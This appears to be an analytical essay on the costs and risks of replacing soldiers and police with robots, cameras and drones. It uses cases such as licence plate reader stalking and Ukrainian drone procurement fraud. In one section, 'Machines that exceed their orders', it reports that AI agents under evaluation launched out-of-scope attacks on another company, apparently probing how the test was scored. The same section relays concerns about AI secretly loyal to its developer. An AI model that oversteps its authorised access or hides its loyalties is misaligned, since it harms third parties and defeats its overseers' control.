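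Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991 a KGB special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But civilians cannot count on soldiers to refuse. A soldier who refuses may be shot, and most of the German army carried out its orders in the Soviet Union even though some generals complained about them.

Engineers could also design a machine to refuse, as Arkin wanted. A ruler who wanted to terrorise a district would not buy such a machine, or would have its refusals removed, but one who wanted to protect civilians from his own officers might buy it. A station commander in Kinshasa could get his street officers to bring in drivers on false charges. If the ruler's engineers programmed a machine to accept only lawful charges, and the commander could not change the program, he could not use it to fill his quota and would have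 a reason to bribe the engineers.

### Machines that exceed their orders

The machines that police and armies now use have no private appetites. A camera, for example, cannot spend money. But a machine without greed may still do things its owner does not want.

AI agents under test in 2026 acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company during a security evaluation. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported out-of-scope attacks in simulated tests.

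None of these agents robbed anyone to enrich itself, so their behaviour was not predation. A wage premium would not have stopped them, because they had no wages to lose. Their owners had to rely on testing, limits on the agents' access and people who could shut them down, all of which cost money. So a ruler might still have to supervise machines that have no private appetites. But these were software agents, so the tests are only weak evidence of what an armed patrol robot would do.

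A machine can also serve the appetites of someone other than its owner. Forethought worries that a developer could build an AI system that appears to serve the army while secretly following the developer's orders. It says this would currently be very hard to do undetected in a prominent system, because the deception that researchers have trained into AI so far is basic and easy to discover. It expects hiding such loyalties to become easier as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

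### Officers who tracked their former partners

American police have already automated one part of an enforcer's work, watching who goes where. Automated licence plate readers are roadside cameras that photograph passing cars, read their plates and store the time and place in a database that officers can search. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras and 140,000 active users. The cameras have no private motives, but some of the officers who can search the database have a personal interest in particular drivers.

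The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, describes a police chief near Atlanta who used the network to look up the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and four in the morning. He sent the woman messages about where she had been, and she had nobody in his department to complain to. Police arrested him in November 2025, and he died before his trial.

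The investigation found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. In 26 of the cases, police or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Such searches serve private appetites and can lead to violence, although looking up a car is not itself predation in the sense of looting, extortion or violence. According to an investigator's report, a Florida officer who had tracked his girlfriend went to her apartment, grabbed her and reminded her that he carried a gun. He later pleaded no contest to unauthorised use of computers.

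The number of known cases of police misusing license plate readers has grown quickly. CBS News' *Former Georgia police officer charged with misuse of license plate reader system* reports that CBS Atlanta has counted more than three dozen law enforcement officials arrested or charged since August 2026. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, listed 279 incidents in October, though some involve camera errors or weak security. Part of the increase probably comes from police and reporters looking harder.

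Flock's managers say that officers who misuse the system are a small share of its users. Fifty officers out of 140,000 users would be about one in 2,800. The true share must be higher, because the count includes only officers who came to the authorities' attention, but nobody knows by how much. It is also not known whether plate readers increased stalking, since officers misused police databases long before Flock existed.

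Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that the Georgia chief "was going to do this, one way or another", but that is doubtful. The chief worked 15 miles from the woman's home. Without the cameras he would have had to follow her himself or send his officers, and either would have taken time and risked someone noticing. The network let him track her in seconds from wherever he was. Plate readers gave him more to gain from abuse and probably lowered his risk of getting caught.

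### Complete records that nobody read

Flock logs every search with the officer's name, which should make an abusive officer much easier to catch than a soldier who loots at night. If an auditor checked a random 1% of searches, the chance of missing all 600 of the chief's searches would be $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.2%.

Few police departments checked how their officers used license plate readers. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes dozens of stalking cases, most of which first came to light after a victim complained and only a few through an internal investigation. The police in Katy, Texas, have no record of auditing an officer's searches before his ex-wife complained about him, according to Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits*. The officer has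 pleaded not guilty to stalking.

To recognise an abusive search, an auditor also depends on the reason the officer typed in. In Norfolk, Virginia, police ran 230,000 searches in two years and gave one of three reasons ("cj", "stolen" or "inv") for nearly a third of them. According to the Institute for Justice, nobody noticed that one officer kept typing "la la la la".

Auditors can sometimes spot possible misuse just by counting searches. In Macon County, North Carolina, one deputy made 28% of the county's Flock searches over two years, according to WFAE's *Tracking Flock use in a small county* (2026). In October 2026, three months after the county cancelled its contract and removed most of the cameras, the sheriff's office fired him for misusing the system. State investigators have not finished their work, so his heavy use is not yet proof of what he was doing.

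Police departments are now tightening their checks. Katy requires monthly random audits and a quarterly audit of every officer with access, and officers must enter a case number for each search. Flock introduced software in April 2026 that flags suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car. In August it said it would require all police customers to adopt stronger controls by the end of the year. These measures will probably catch more officers like the Georgia chief, as long as someone outside the chief's control reads the alerts.

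Several of the 2026 cases became public only because reporters studied search logs released under American public records laws. Victims also found their own plates on a website that collects these logs. A ruler who keeps such logs secret loses this free supervision and has to depend on auditors he pays.

### Theft on the way to the front

Automated enforcers also have to be bought, stored and accounted for, and the people who do this can steal from the ruler. Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, which has bought drones in a hurry since Russia's full-scale invasion and has an independent agency, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), to investigate the contracts. The details of the following cases are investigators' allegations.

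In 2023 a state communications agency bought 5,100 drones for the armed forces at 60 to 90% above the market price. *NABU and SAPO have completed their investigation*, on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, puts the loss at 254 million hryvnias, or roughly $7 million at the time. At market prices, the same money would have bought at least 3,000 more drones. Officials allegedly chose the winners beforehand and brought in other companies to pose as competitors. They invited one company to bid a few days before it legally existed.

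NABU's *Corruption in procurement of UAVs and electronic warfare systems* describes a smaller case, in which a National Guard unit paid nearly 10 million hryvnias for attack drones, at least 3 million too much. The overpayment went to a group that included a member of parliament and the head of a city's military administration. An earlier notice, NABU's *Six suspected of corruption in procurement of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment*, put the overpayment at about $80,000. NABU's *USD 1 million for unimpeded supply of drones* concerns a border guard official and a drone manufacturer suspected of demanding a bribe over an 825 million hryvnia purchase.

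Theft can continue after delivery. Babel's *Правоохоронці викрили схему привласнення безпілотників із проєкту «Армія дронів»* reports that a Ukrainian unit commander is suspected of writing off about 343 state-supplied drones between November 2024 and March 2026 and passing them to civilians to sell. The drones were worth more than 15.2 million hryvnias, or about 44,000 each. This reverses the ghost soldier fraud, because the commander allegedly reported that drones no longer existed when they did. Front-line units lose drones constantly, so a false write-off is hard to spot.

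Such fraud also occurs in countries that are not at war. Townhall's *Two Florida Men Charged in $1.25M Bribery Scheme to Win Army Contracts* (2026) reports an American indictment over a technology testing site in Hawaii, in which two contractors are accused of agreeing to bribe an army employee and adding the bribes to the government's bill.

These thefts took money from the state and its army, whereas a looting soldier takes it from a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper is better off, but the ruler may not be, since he loses perhaps 12 cents of tax when a soldier destroys a dollar of output, but the whole dollar when an official overcharges him by a dollar. The Ukrainian cases don't show how much more or less an army loses to theft when it relies on machines, because armies also overpay for food, fuel and uniforms. Ukraine also prosecutes these cases, so more of them become known.

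### Five operators instead of a hundred guards

If the operators' private wants are now the ones that matter, the ruler has to pay them a premium. Suppose a ruler has 100 guards who could each steal $50 a month, and the detection probability is 0.5. The formula gives a premium of $50 each, or $5,000 a month. He replaces the guards with machines run by five operators, who could each gain $1,000 a month by selling information, padding contracts or writing off equipment. At the same detection probability, each operator needs a premium of $1,000, so the total is still $5,000.

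The total premium depends on how much people could steal between them and how likely they are to get caught, not on how many people there are. Automation therefore lowers the cost of deterrence only if it reduces the total they could steal or makes detection more likely.

| Detection probability for operators | Total monthly premium for five operators |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $45,000 |
| 0.25 | $15,000 |
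| 0.5 | $5,000 |
| 0.8 | $1,250 |

A ruler should find it easier to watch five operators at desks than 100 guards in the streets. The operators' computers can record everything they do, and he can afford to pay an honest auditor to read the records. If this monitoring raises the detection probability to 0.8, automation cuts the premium by three-quarters. He can also require two operators to approve each purchase or search, so that neither can steal without the other's help.

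But operators may be able to hide misconduct in ways that guards cannot. The person who maintains the logs may be able to change them, and an ordinary inspector may not understand a technical fraud. If the detection probability falls to 0.1, the premium is nine times what the ruler paid the guards. Random checks work well against an officer who makes 600 searches, but they are much less likely to catch a buyer who rigs one large contract a year.

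An operator could also gain more than a corrupt guard, because a guard can rob only the people he meets, while an operator might be able to sell records of the movements of everyone in a city. If each operator could gain $3,000 a month instead of $1,000, the premium at a detection probability of 0.5 would be $15,000.

Replacing soldiers with machines may also save less on preventing coups than it seems to. In the earlier example, a worker earns 1, a soldier in a military government earns 10, and keeping 100 soldiers loyal costs about 352 in all if a coup has a 30% chance of success. If five operators could stage the coup with machines and split the same spoils, each would get 200. Keeping them loyal would cost about 58 each, or 288 in all, a saving of less than a fifth. If five people can plot more easily than 100, and their chance of success is 40%, the total rises to 383, which is more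 than the soldiers cost.

This assumes that the five could run the country without help, which would require far more capable machines than today's. Forethought proposes that no one person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments should buy these systems from several suppliers. Both safeguards would make a coup less likely to succeed, but governments would have to pay more operators.

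The premium is only part of the cost comparison between guards and machines, along with the large saving from paying 95 fewer ordinary wages and the cost of the machines. The premium also does little to prevent abuses that are not for money. A wage high enough to stop an operator from selling data may not stop him from tracking his former wife.

### Harm that nobody profits from

Honest operators and machines without greed can still harm innocent people by mistake. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, explain why this is hard to avoid when a government uses AI to look for dissidents. The system gives each person a risk score, and officials choose the score at which the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people.

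False alarms outnumber correct ones because dissidents are rare. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. In a city of a million, it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 threats. It will also flag 1% of everyone else, or 9,999 innocent people, so about 99% of those flagged will have done nothing. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 1,000 but catch only 50 of the threats, and about 95% of those flagged would still be innocent.

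People have less reason to obey if they expect the police to bother them whatever they do, just as soldiers have less reason to obey when courts punish the innocent along with the guilty. Neither higher wages nor courts-martial would help, because no enforcer is gaining from the abuse.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument applies best to searches of a whole population for unknown opponents. They accept that AI can work well when the police already have a suspect and only want to confirm his identity. A machine that guards a gate and checks faces against a staff list should therefore make far fewer mistakes than one that searches a population. Human enforcers also make mistakes, which Anastasopoulos and Lian do not compare with those of machines.

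Machines make mistakes even when reading number plates, a much simpler task. In September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, went to an innocent couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn after a Flock camera misidentified their truck, according to the Institute for Justice. The camera's error was only part of the cause, because officers acted on it without checking it well enough.

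A government can have people check each alert before the police act, but this takes time and money, and reviewers may have thousands of alerts to get through. A reviewer can also demand money to clear a flagged person, much as Kinshasa's judicial police offered to drop a charge for a bribe. The person cannot easily prove that the alert was wrong, since he probably does not know what caused it.

Frequent errors also make deliberate abuse harder to see. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave each resident a green, yellow or red health code, which determined whether they could travel or leave home. People often got red codes without a clear explanation. In 2022, after a corruption scandal set off a run on several rural banks in Henan province, customers wanted to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them.

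## What automated enforcers cost, and when they are cheaper

Even if its operators are honest, a machine is worth buying only if it does an enforcer's work for less than the enforcer costs. As of late 2026, machines do much of the surveillance, a little of the patrolling, and a large share of the killing on Ukraine's front line. People still make nearly all the arrests, search houses, and hold most of the ground.

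### What machines do, and what people still do

Automation is most advanced in surveillance. According to Tokson's *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), analysts estimate that China has more than half of the world's surveillance cameras, and many of them recognise faces. American police use software to search recorded video for a particular car or piece of clothing, and to flag unusual activity such as somebody in an alley at night. A few people at desks can now watch an area that once needed many patrols.

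Patrol robots depend more on police officers. In China, some scan faces in public places and follow a wanted person until the police arrive. Others can knock a suspect over or fire a net at him. In 2023, New York's police leased a robot to patrol a subway station. The mayor put the rent at about $9 an hour, well below the minimum wage. But the robot could not use stairs, officers had to accompany it, and by February 2024 it was in storage.

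Ukraine now uses armed ground robots as well as drones at the front. In July 2026 an unmanned boat carried one to Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast that commandos had raided in person two years earlier, and the robot went ashore and fired on targets. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes the raid, but reports that in one brigade with its own robot battalion, only 2% of the robots' tasks are combat and about 95% are carrying supplies or evacuating casualties. In the autumn Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

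Robots have held ground on a small scale. In the summer of 2025 a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, defended a road junction for 45 days, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Drones watched the approaches continuously, and an operator about 10 kilometres away fired once they had confirmed a threat. A crew serviced the robot every two days, which took four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries, according to Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). If the robot left the junction for servicing, the post was empty 4 to 8% of the time. The story comes from the unit and the robot's manufacturer, which both have an interest in promoting it.

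Elsewhere on the front, machines have reduced the number of soldiers without removing them all. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). Kirichenko (2026) argues in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that drones will matter a great deal but cannot replace infantry.

Arrests and searches are harder to automate. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that, according to Ukraine's defence minister, more than 100 Russian soldiers laid down their arms last winter thanks to unmanned systems. A drone can show a surrendering soldier where to walk, but someone still has to search and guard him. New York has robot dogs that can open doors, but searching a home also means moving furniture, questioning the residents and deciding what to take.

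Much predation happens in the work that people still do, such as searching houses and running checkpoints, because it brings soldiers face to face with people they can rob. Replacing a lookout with a camera does not affect this. Robots at the front could still prevent some looting by replacing soldiers who might rob civilians after a defeat, as troops did when they sacked Minova after losing a battle.

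### The price of a robot

Most published prices for Ukraine's ground robots come from people who make or use them. The manufacturer of the Droid TW 12.7 charges $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025). Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, puts ground robots in general at $10,000 to $30,000. TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'* gives an average of $30,000, or $50,000 with a heavy machine gun, without naming a source. The manufacturer's price for the Droid may not include the gun.

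Ukraine's government contracts provide a rough check on the price of a ground robot. In April 2026 the defence minister announced a plan to order 25,000 of them in the first half of the year. By then the state had signed 19 contracts worth about $250 million, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. That averages about $10,000 per robot if the contracts covered the whole order, and more if they covered only part of it.

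Western robots appear to cost far more. The commander of a Ukrainian robot company said that $10,000 Ukrainian machines outperform $400,000 Western ones (Novyny.LIVE, *$10K Ukrainian combat robots outperform $400K Western systems*). He was praising his own side's equipment, so the real gap may be smaller. The US Defense Department has committed more than $115 million to ground robots in 2026 (UNITED24 Media, *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*). At $400,000 each, that would buy fewer than 290 robots, even if none of it were spent on development.

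Cameras are much cheaper. The vendor Flock has typically charged American police about $3,000 a year for each license plate reader, including the software. Congo pays a soldier about the same amount per year.

### How long a robot lasts

A robot's yearly cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. A commander told Mukhina (*Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, 2026) that near Kupiansk, in north-eastern Ukraine, mines and small explosive drones now destroy robots after three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. For a $30,000 robot, this raises the purchase cost per mission from about $2,000–2,500 to $7,500–10,000.

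One Ukrainian brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day, according to a manufacturer whom Bidochko cites. Even at $10,000 each, replacing them would cost $7 million to $18 million a year. The same money would pay 2,000 to 5,000 Congolese soldiers $300 a month for a year.

TechRadar gives a less bleak account, reporting that Ukraine loses 10 to 15% of the robots it deploys and that units repair many of those. Loss figures are unreliable, though. Ukraine says it has hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

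A robot guarding a warehouse in a peaceful town should last much longer than one in Ukraine. But a ruler who needs enforcers against an armed rebellion cannot count on that, because rebels who learn where a robot is can shoot it, steal it or lay a mine in its path.

### Batteries, spare parts and radio links

Ukrainian officers told Washington Technology that they never have enough battery charge or ammunition, and that each robot may need two to four batteries. Crews in one brigade spend hours charging while delivery requests pile up. When a robot runs out of power or gets stuck in mud, soldiers walk several kilometres to recover it at risk of drone attack, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. A ruler with poor roads and little electricity would also have to pay for generators, fuel and people to carry them.

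Repairs are complicated because Ukraine has so many models of ground robot. Nearly 300 companies make 550 types, according to UNIAN's *Не нові дрони, а сервіс* (2026). One platoon commander received 40 to 50 models, and only one was ready to use on delivery. A unit could buy from only one or two developers, but a missile strike on a factory or a missing shipment from China could then leave it without parts. Using many models spreads that risk but creates a "logistical hell", according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*.

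Communications get more expensive as distances grow. Bidochko reports that manufacturers designed many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but that supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres or more through the area drones can reach. Units switch between radio, satellite internet, fibre-optic cable and flying relays. If the video link breaks, the robot may sit in a crater until the enemy finds it. Since mid-2026 Russia has also jammed the satellite frequencies that Ukrainian terminals use.

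RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that putting more computing power on the robot would make it less dependent on the link, but more expensive and complex. Doing the computing elsewhere keeps the robot cheap but leaves the link as the weak point.

A ruler also has to stop other people from taking over his machines. In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take control of one, which could then infect others nearby. A bribed guard might let a gang through one checkpoint, but a single software flaw could open every post that uses the same model. To guard against this, the ruler has to pay people to test and update the software for as long as the machines are in service.

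Software needs more upkeep in war than in an office. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on America's planned missile shield because he thought nobody could make its software reliable before its first use. He pointed out that programmers usually fixed military software in the field, and that helicopters flew them out to Navy ships to do it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* uses his objections to argue that automation, besides replacing people, creates work for those who build, repair and adapt the systems. An army that replaces guards with robots will therefore need technicians it did not employ before.

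### How many people a machine needs

Most of Ukraine's machines still need a human operator. The head of Ark Robotics, a robot manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, and Bidochko reports that each additional drone generally requires another operator. Ground robots travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, so one mission can require hours of uninterrupted attention. A Ukrainian captain told the Kyiv Independent that commanding one takes a crew.

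Operators are also hard to find. Driving a ground robot is more difficult than flying a drone because there are many more obstacles. Training can take a few months, and not every brigade can spare soldiers for that long, according to Open Forum's *Metal goes first*.

Large military drones need even more people. According to the US Air Force in 2011, keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who watched the video. The same number of people could staff 33 guard posts round the clock. However, a Predator watches a much larger area than a guard, and software has probably reduced the number of analysts since then.

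Better software could let one person supervise several robots. Developers are working on robots that can navigate without satellite signals and can carry on or return by themselves after losing contact. Policy also limits the automation of weapons. Civilians still live near the front, and Ukrainian officials insist that a soldier remain part of the decision to fire.

### One post, round the clock

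Suppose a ruler wants one post guarded at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so if each guard works about 40, he needs five guards, allowing for leave and illness.

In Congo, official pay after the 2025 raise is $200 to $400 a month. The wage premium adds $15 a month, and supervision and justice add $20, as in the earlier example of a soldier who expects to serve ten months. Five guards then cost $14,100 a year at the lower wage and $26,100 at the higher one. If a guard in a rich state costs $100,000 a year with benefits, plus $10,000 for the premium, supervision and justice, five guards cost $550,000 a year.

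The yearly cost of guarding the post with a robot is

$$M = \frac{P}{L} + U + \frac{5c}{k}$$

where $P$ is the robot's price, $L$ is how many years it lasts, $U$ is yearly upkeep, $c$ is the yearly cost of an operator, and $k$ is the number of robots that one operator can run at once. The 5 appears because someone has to be at the controls day and night.

A robot is assumed to cost $30,000 in Congo and $400,000, the Western price, in the rich state. In both, it is assumed to last three years in a quiet place, with annual upkeep of 20% of its price for batteries, repairs, software, communications and security. Operators in Congo cost twice as much as guards, because few people have the skills and operators can steal more. In the rich state an operator costs $150,000. The upkeep, lifespan and operators' wages are guesses, so the comparisons between columns are more useful than the exact totals.

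| Yearly cost of one post | Congo, $200 a month | Congo, $400 a month | Rich state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five guards | $14,100 | $26,100 | $550,000 |
| Robot, one per operator | $44,200 | $68,200 | $963,000 |
| Robot, two per operator | $30,100 | $42,100 | $588,000 |
| Robot, five per operator | $21,600 | $26,400 | $363,000 |
| Robot, ten per operator | $18,800 | $21,200 | $288,000 |

Robots are more expensive than guards everywhere if each robot needs its own operator, as is roughly the case in Ukraine today. The ruler then replaces five guards with five operators who are paid more.

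In the rich state, robots become cheaper once an operator can run three of them, or two at the Ukrainian price. In Congo, at $400 a month, an operator has to run at least six. At $200, robots never become cheaper, because the machine and its upkeep cost $16,000 a year, not counting the operator.

Little of the saving comes from no longer having to restrain the guards. The wage premium, supervision and justice cost $2,100 a year at a Congolese post, which is 15% of the total at the lower wage and 8% at the higher one. In the rich state they make up 9% of the total. Whether a robot is cheaper therefore depends mostly on ordinary wages, which the ruler would have to pay even if the guards needed no restraining.

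### How the answer changes

The robot's lifespan matters as much as wages. With five robots per operator, the yearly cost is:

| Robot lasts | Congo, $200 a month | Congo, $400 a month | Rich state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $71,600 | $76,400 | $1,030,000 |
| One year | $41,600 | $46,400 | $630,000 |
| Three years | $21,600 | $26,400 | $363,000 |
| Ten years | $14,600 | $19,400 | $270,000 |
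| Five guards instead | $14,100 | $26,100 | $550,000 |

A rich state breaks even if the robot lasts about 15 months. In Congo, at $400 a month, the robot has to last a little over three years to break even, and at $200 a month even ten years is not enough.

If a robot lasts three years and an operator runs five of them, robots become cheaper than soldiers in Congo when soldiers earn more than about $410 a month. With ten robots per operator, the figure is about $300. With only two, robots are never cheaper at any wage, because an operator who costs twice as much as a soldier uses up everything the ruler saves on soldiers.

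These sums leave out soldiers' food, uniforms and barracks, so they overstate the relative cost of robots. But they also leave out the spare robots a ruler needs to guard posts while crews service the others, and the overhead drones that the robot at the road junction relied on. Some posts would also need people, because a robot can't search a car or arrest the driver.

Cameras do better than robots in a poor country. Suppose ten posts each have a $3,000 camera, with one person watching all ten and a two-man patrol ready to respond, day and night. With the watcher paid as an operator, each post costs about $8,600 a year at Congo's lower wage, compared with $14,100 for five guards. In the rich state it costs about $188,000, compared with $550,000. But the patrol may arrive too late, and the $3,000 figure depends on reliable electricity and a mobile network, which much of eastern Congo lacks.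 The ruler also still employs a patrol that can rob people, though it is a fifth the size of the guard force it replaced.

### Why Ukraine buys robots anyway

Ukraine's robots mostly do not have to cost less than a soldier's wage, because they replace people who would probably be killed. The state pays a dead soldier's family 15 million hryvnias, or about $340,000. In one rescue that Bidochko describes, the Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch a trapped soldier, and the seventh brought him back alive. At $10,000 to $30,000 each, the six lost robots cost $60,000 to $180,000, so the rescue was probably cheaper than his death would have been, even without counting the value of his life.

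Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Roughly 200,000 were absent without leave in January 2026, according to the defence minister, cited by Livingstone. In a 2024 General Staff model, systematic use of ground robots cut casualties in the units they support by up to 30%. Bidochko cautions that this depends on features of Ukraine's war, such as a mostly static front and repeated supply routes under constant drone surveillance.

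A ruler who pays little or nothing to the families of dead soldiers would save little or nothing on those payments by using robots. In Congo, which is already behind on its soldiers' pensions, robots could still save lives, but the treasury would save little money as a result.

### When predation costs the ruler nothing

The comparison so far assumes that the ruler would otherwise pay to keep his guards honest, but many rulers don't. If each guard steals $50 a month and the ruler can hire him for $50 less, five guards cost only $9,000 a year at Congo's lower wage, with no premium or supervision to pay for. A robot still costs $21,600 when each operator runs five. At the higher wage, the guards cost $21,000, and an operator has to run at least 11 robots, instead of six, to match that cost.

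The gains from replacing looters with robots go to the people being robbed. Five guards stealing $50 a month each take $3,000 a year from nearby villagers. If the looting stopped and the government taxed the whole $3,000 at 12.5%, roughly the share of Congo's economy that it collects in tax, it would receive $375 a year, far too little to pay for a robot.

Robots make more sense for a ruler whose soldiers are losing him a war by robbing people, but he could instead spend the money on paying the soldiers better. At Congolese wages, pay and supervision are likely to be cheaper. They cost $2,100 per post, while a robot costs $7,500 a year more than the guards when one operator runs five robots.

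### Would autocrats find robots cost-effective?

Heather Roff argued on Duck of Minerva that authoritarian rulers would find autonomous weapons a cheap and reliable way to stay in power. A dictator normally has to reward the soldiers, police and officials who keep him in power. Machines need no rewards, and he could use them to intimidate his supporters as well as his opponents. Roff answered the objection that every regime needs people by pointing out that nobody has yet seen a regime whose enforcers were not human.

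Roff gave no prices, and the calculations above mostly don't support her argument for a poor dictator. His soldiers are cheap, he can let them loot to supplement their wages, and robots still need operators. Her argument fits a rich autocracy much better. A state that pays guards $100,000 a year could save a third of the cost of a post once one person can run five robots. Many governments can already afford cameras.

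Even a poor dictator may pay a few units extremely well to prevent a coup. Suppose he pays his palace guards $610 a month each, about six times an ordinary worker's income of $100. Five guards cost $38,700 a year with premium and supervision, while one robot costs $31,500 if each operator runs five. The robot saves him about a fifth if the operators, who could turn the robots on him, accept twice a guard's pay. The saving disappears if they demand much more.

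In a comment on Roff's post, a reader suggested a nearer-term version in which people control riot robots remotely. There would be fewer operators than riot police, and they would face no danger. They would work in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could keep them in line. This would save on wages only if each operator could do the work of several officers.

Tokson also argues that an automated police force would need far fewer people, so a commander would have fewer to win over, and a government could have "the deterrent power of a massive police force" without paying for one. He cites early evidence that fewer people protest where the authorities have acquired AI surveillance. The claim about staffing is already plausible for cameras, since staff at one desk can monitor many streets. The police robots he describes work without human input most of the time, but people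 still have to maintain them and make the arrests.

An autocrat may also care more about obedience than money. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, soldiers sent to the National Assembly did not fire on the staff who blocked them. A spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle and asked if he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson worries that a machine would have carried out the order. A ruler who expects soldiers to refuse orders might pay several times the price of a guard for a robot that will obey, so dictators might buy robots even if they cost more than guards.

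### Paying first and saving later

A ruler pays for machines up front and recovers the money slowly, if at all. Replacing Congo's 74,000 soldiers in combat zones with one $30,000 robot for every five soldiers would cost $444 million, nearly as much as the 2025 pay rise for all soldiers and police was supposed to cost.

In the Congolese example at $400 a month, with five robots to an operator, each robot saves about $9,700 a year in running costs, so it takes 37 months to pay for itself, one month longer than it lasts. A rich state recovers its money in 15 months. A ruler who fears losing power next year has no use for savings in year three and may prefer to spend the money on the officers who could remove him.

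A government that is short of money can pay its troops late, but its robots will stop working if it stops paying for batteries and spare parts.

Buyers also have to replace robots as models age. Ukrainian units received 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, and UNIAN reports that manufacturers plan to raise output to 50,000 by the end of 2026. At $10,000 to $30,000 each, 50,000 robots would cost between $500 million and $1.5 billion, or 3 to 9% of Congo's 2025 budget. Many will replace machines that the Russians have destroyed or that no longer suit the front. For example, a robot built for a five-kilometre control range is little use on a 20-kilometre supply route.

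Armies that buy slowly suffer most when machines go out of date quickly. Bidochko warns that a procurement system used to ordering a few dozen machines over a decade cannot cope with ordering thousands that will be out of date within months. If enemy jamming or new drones made Congo's robots useless after a year, replacing them would cost another $444 million, compared with about $266 million for a year's wages for the 74,000 soldiers at $300 a month.
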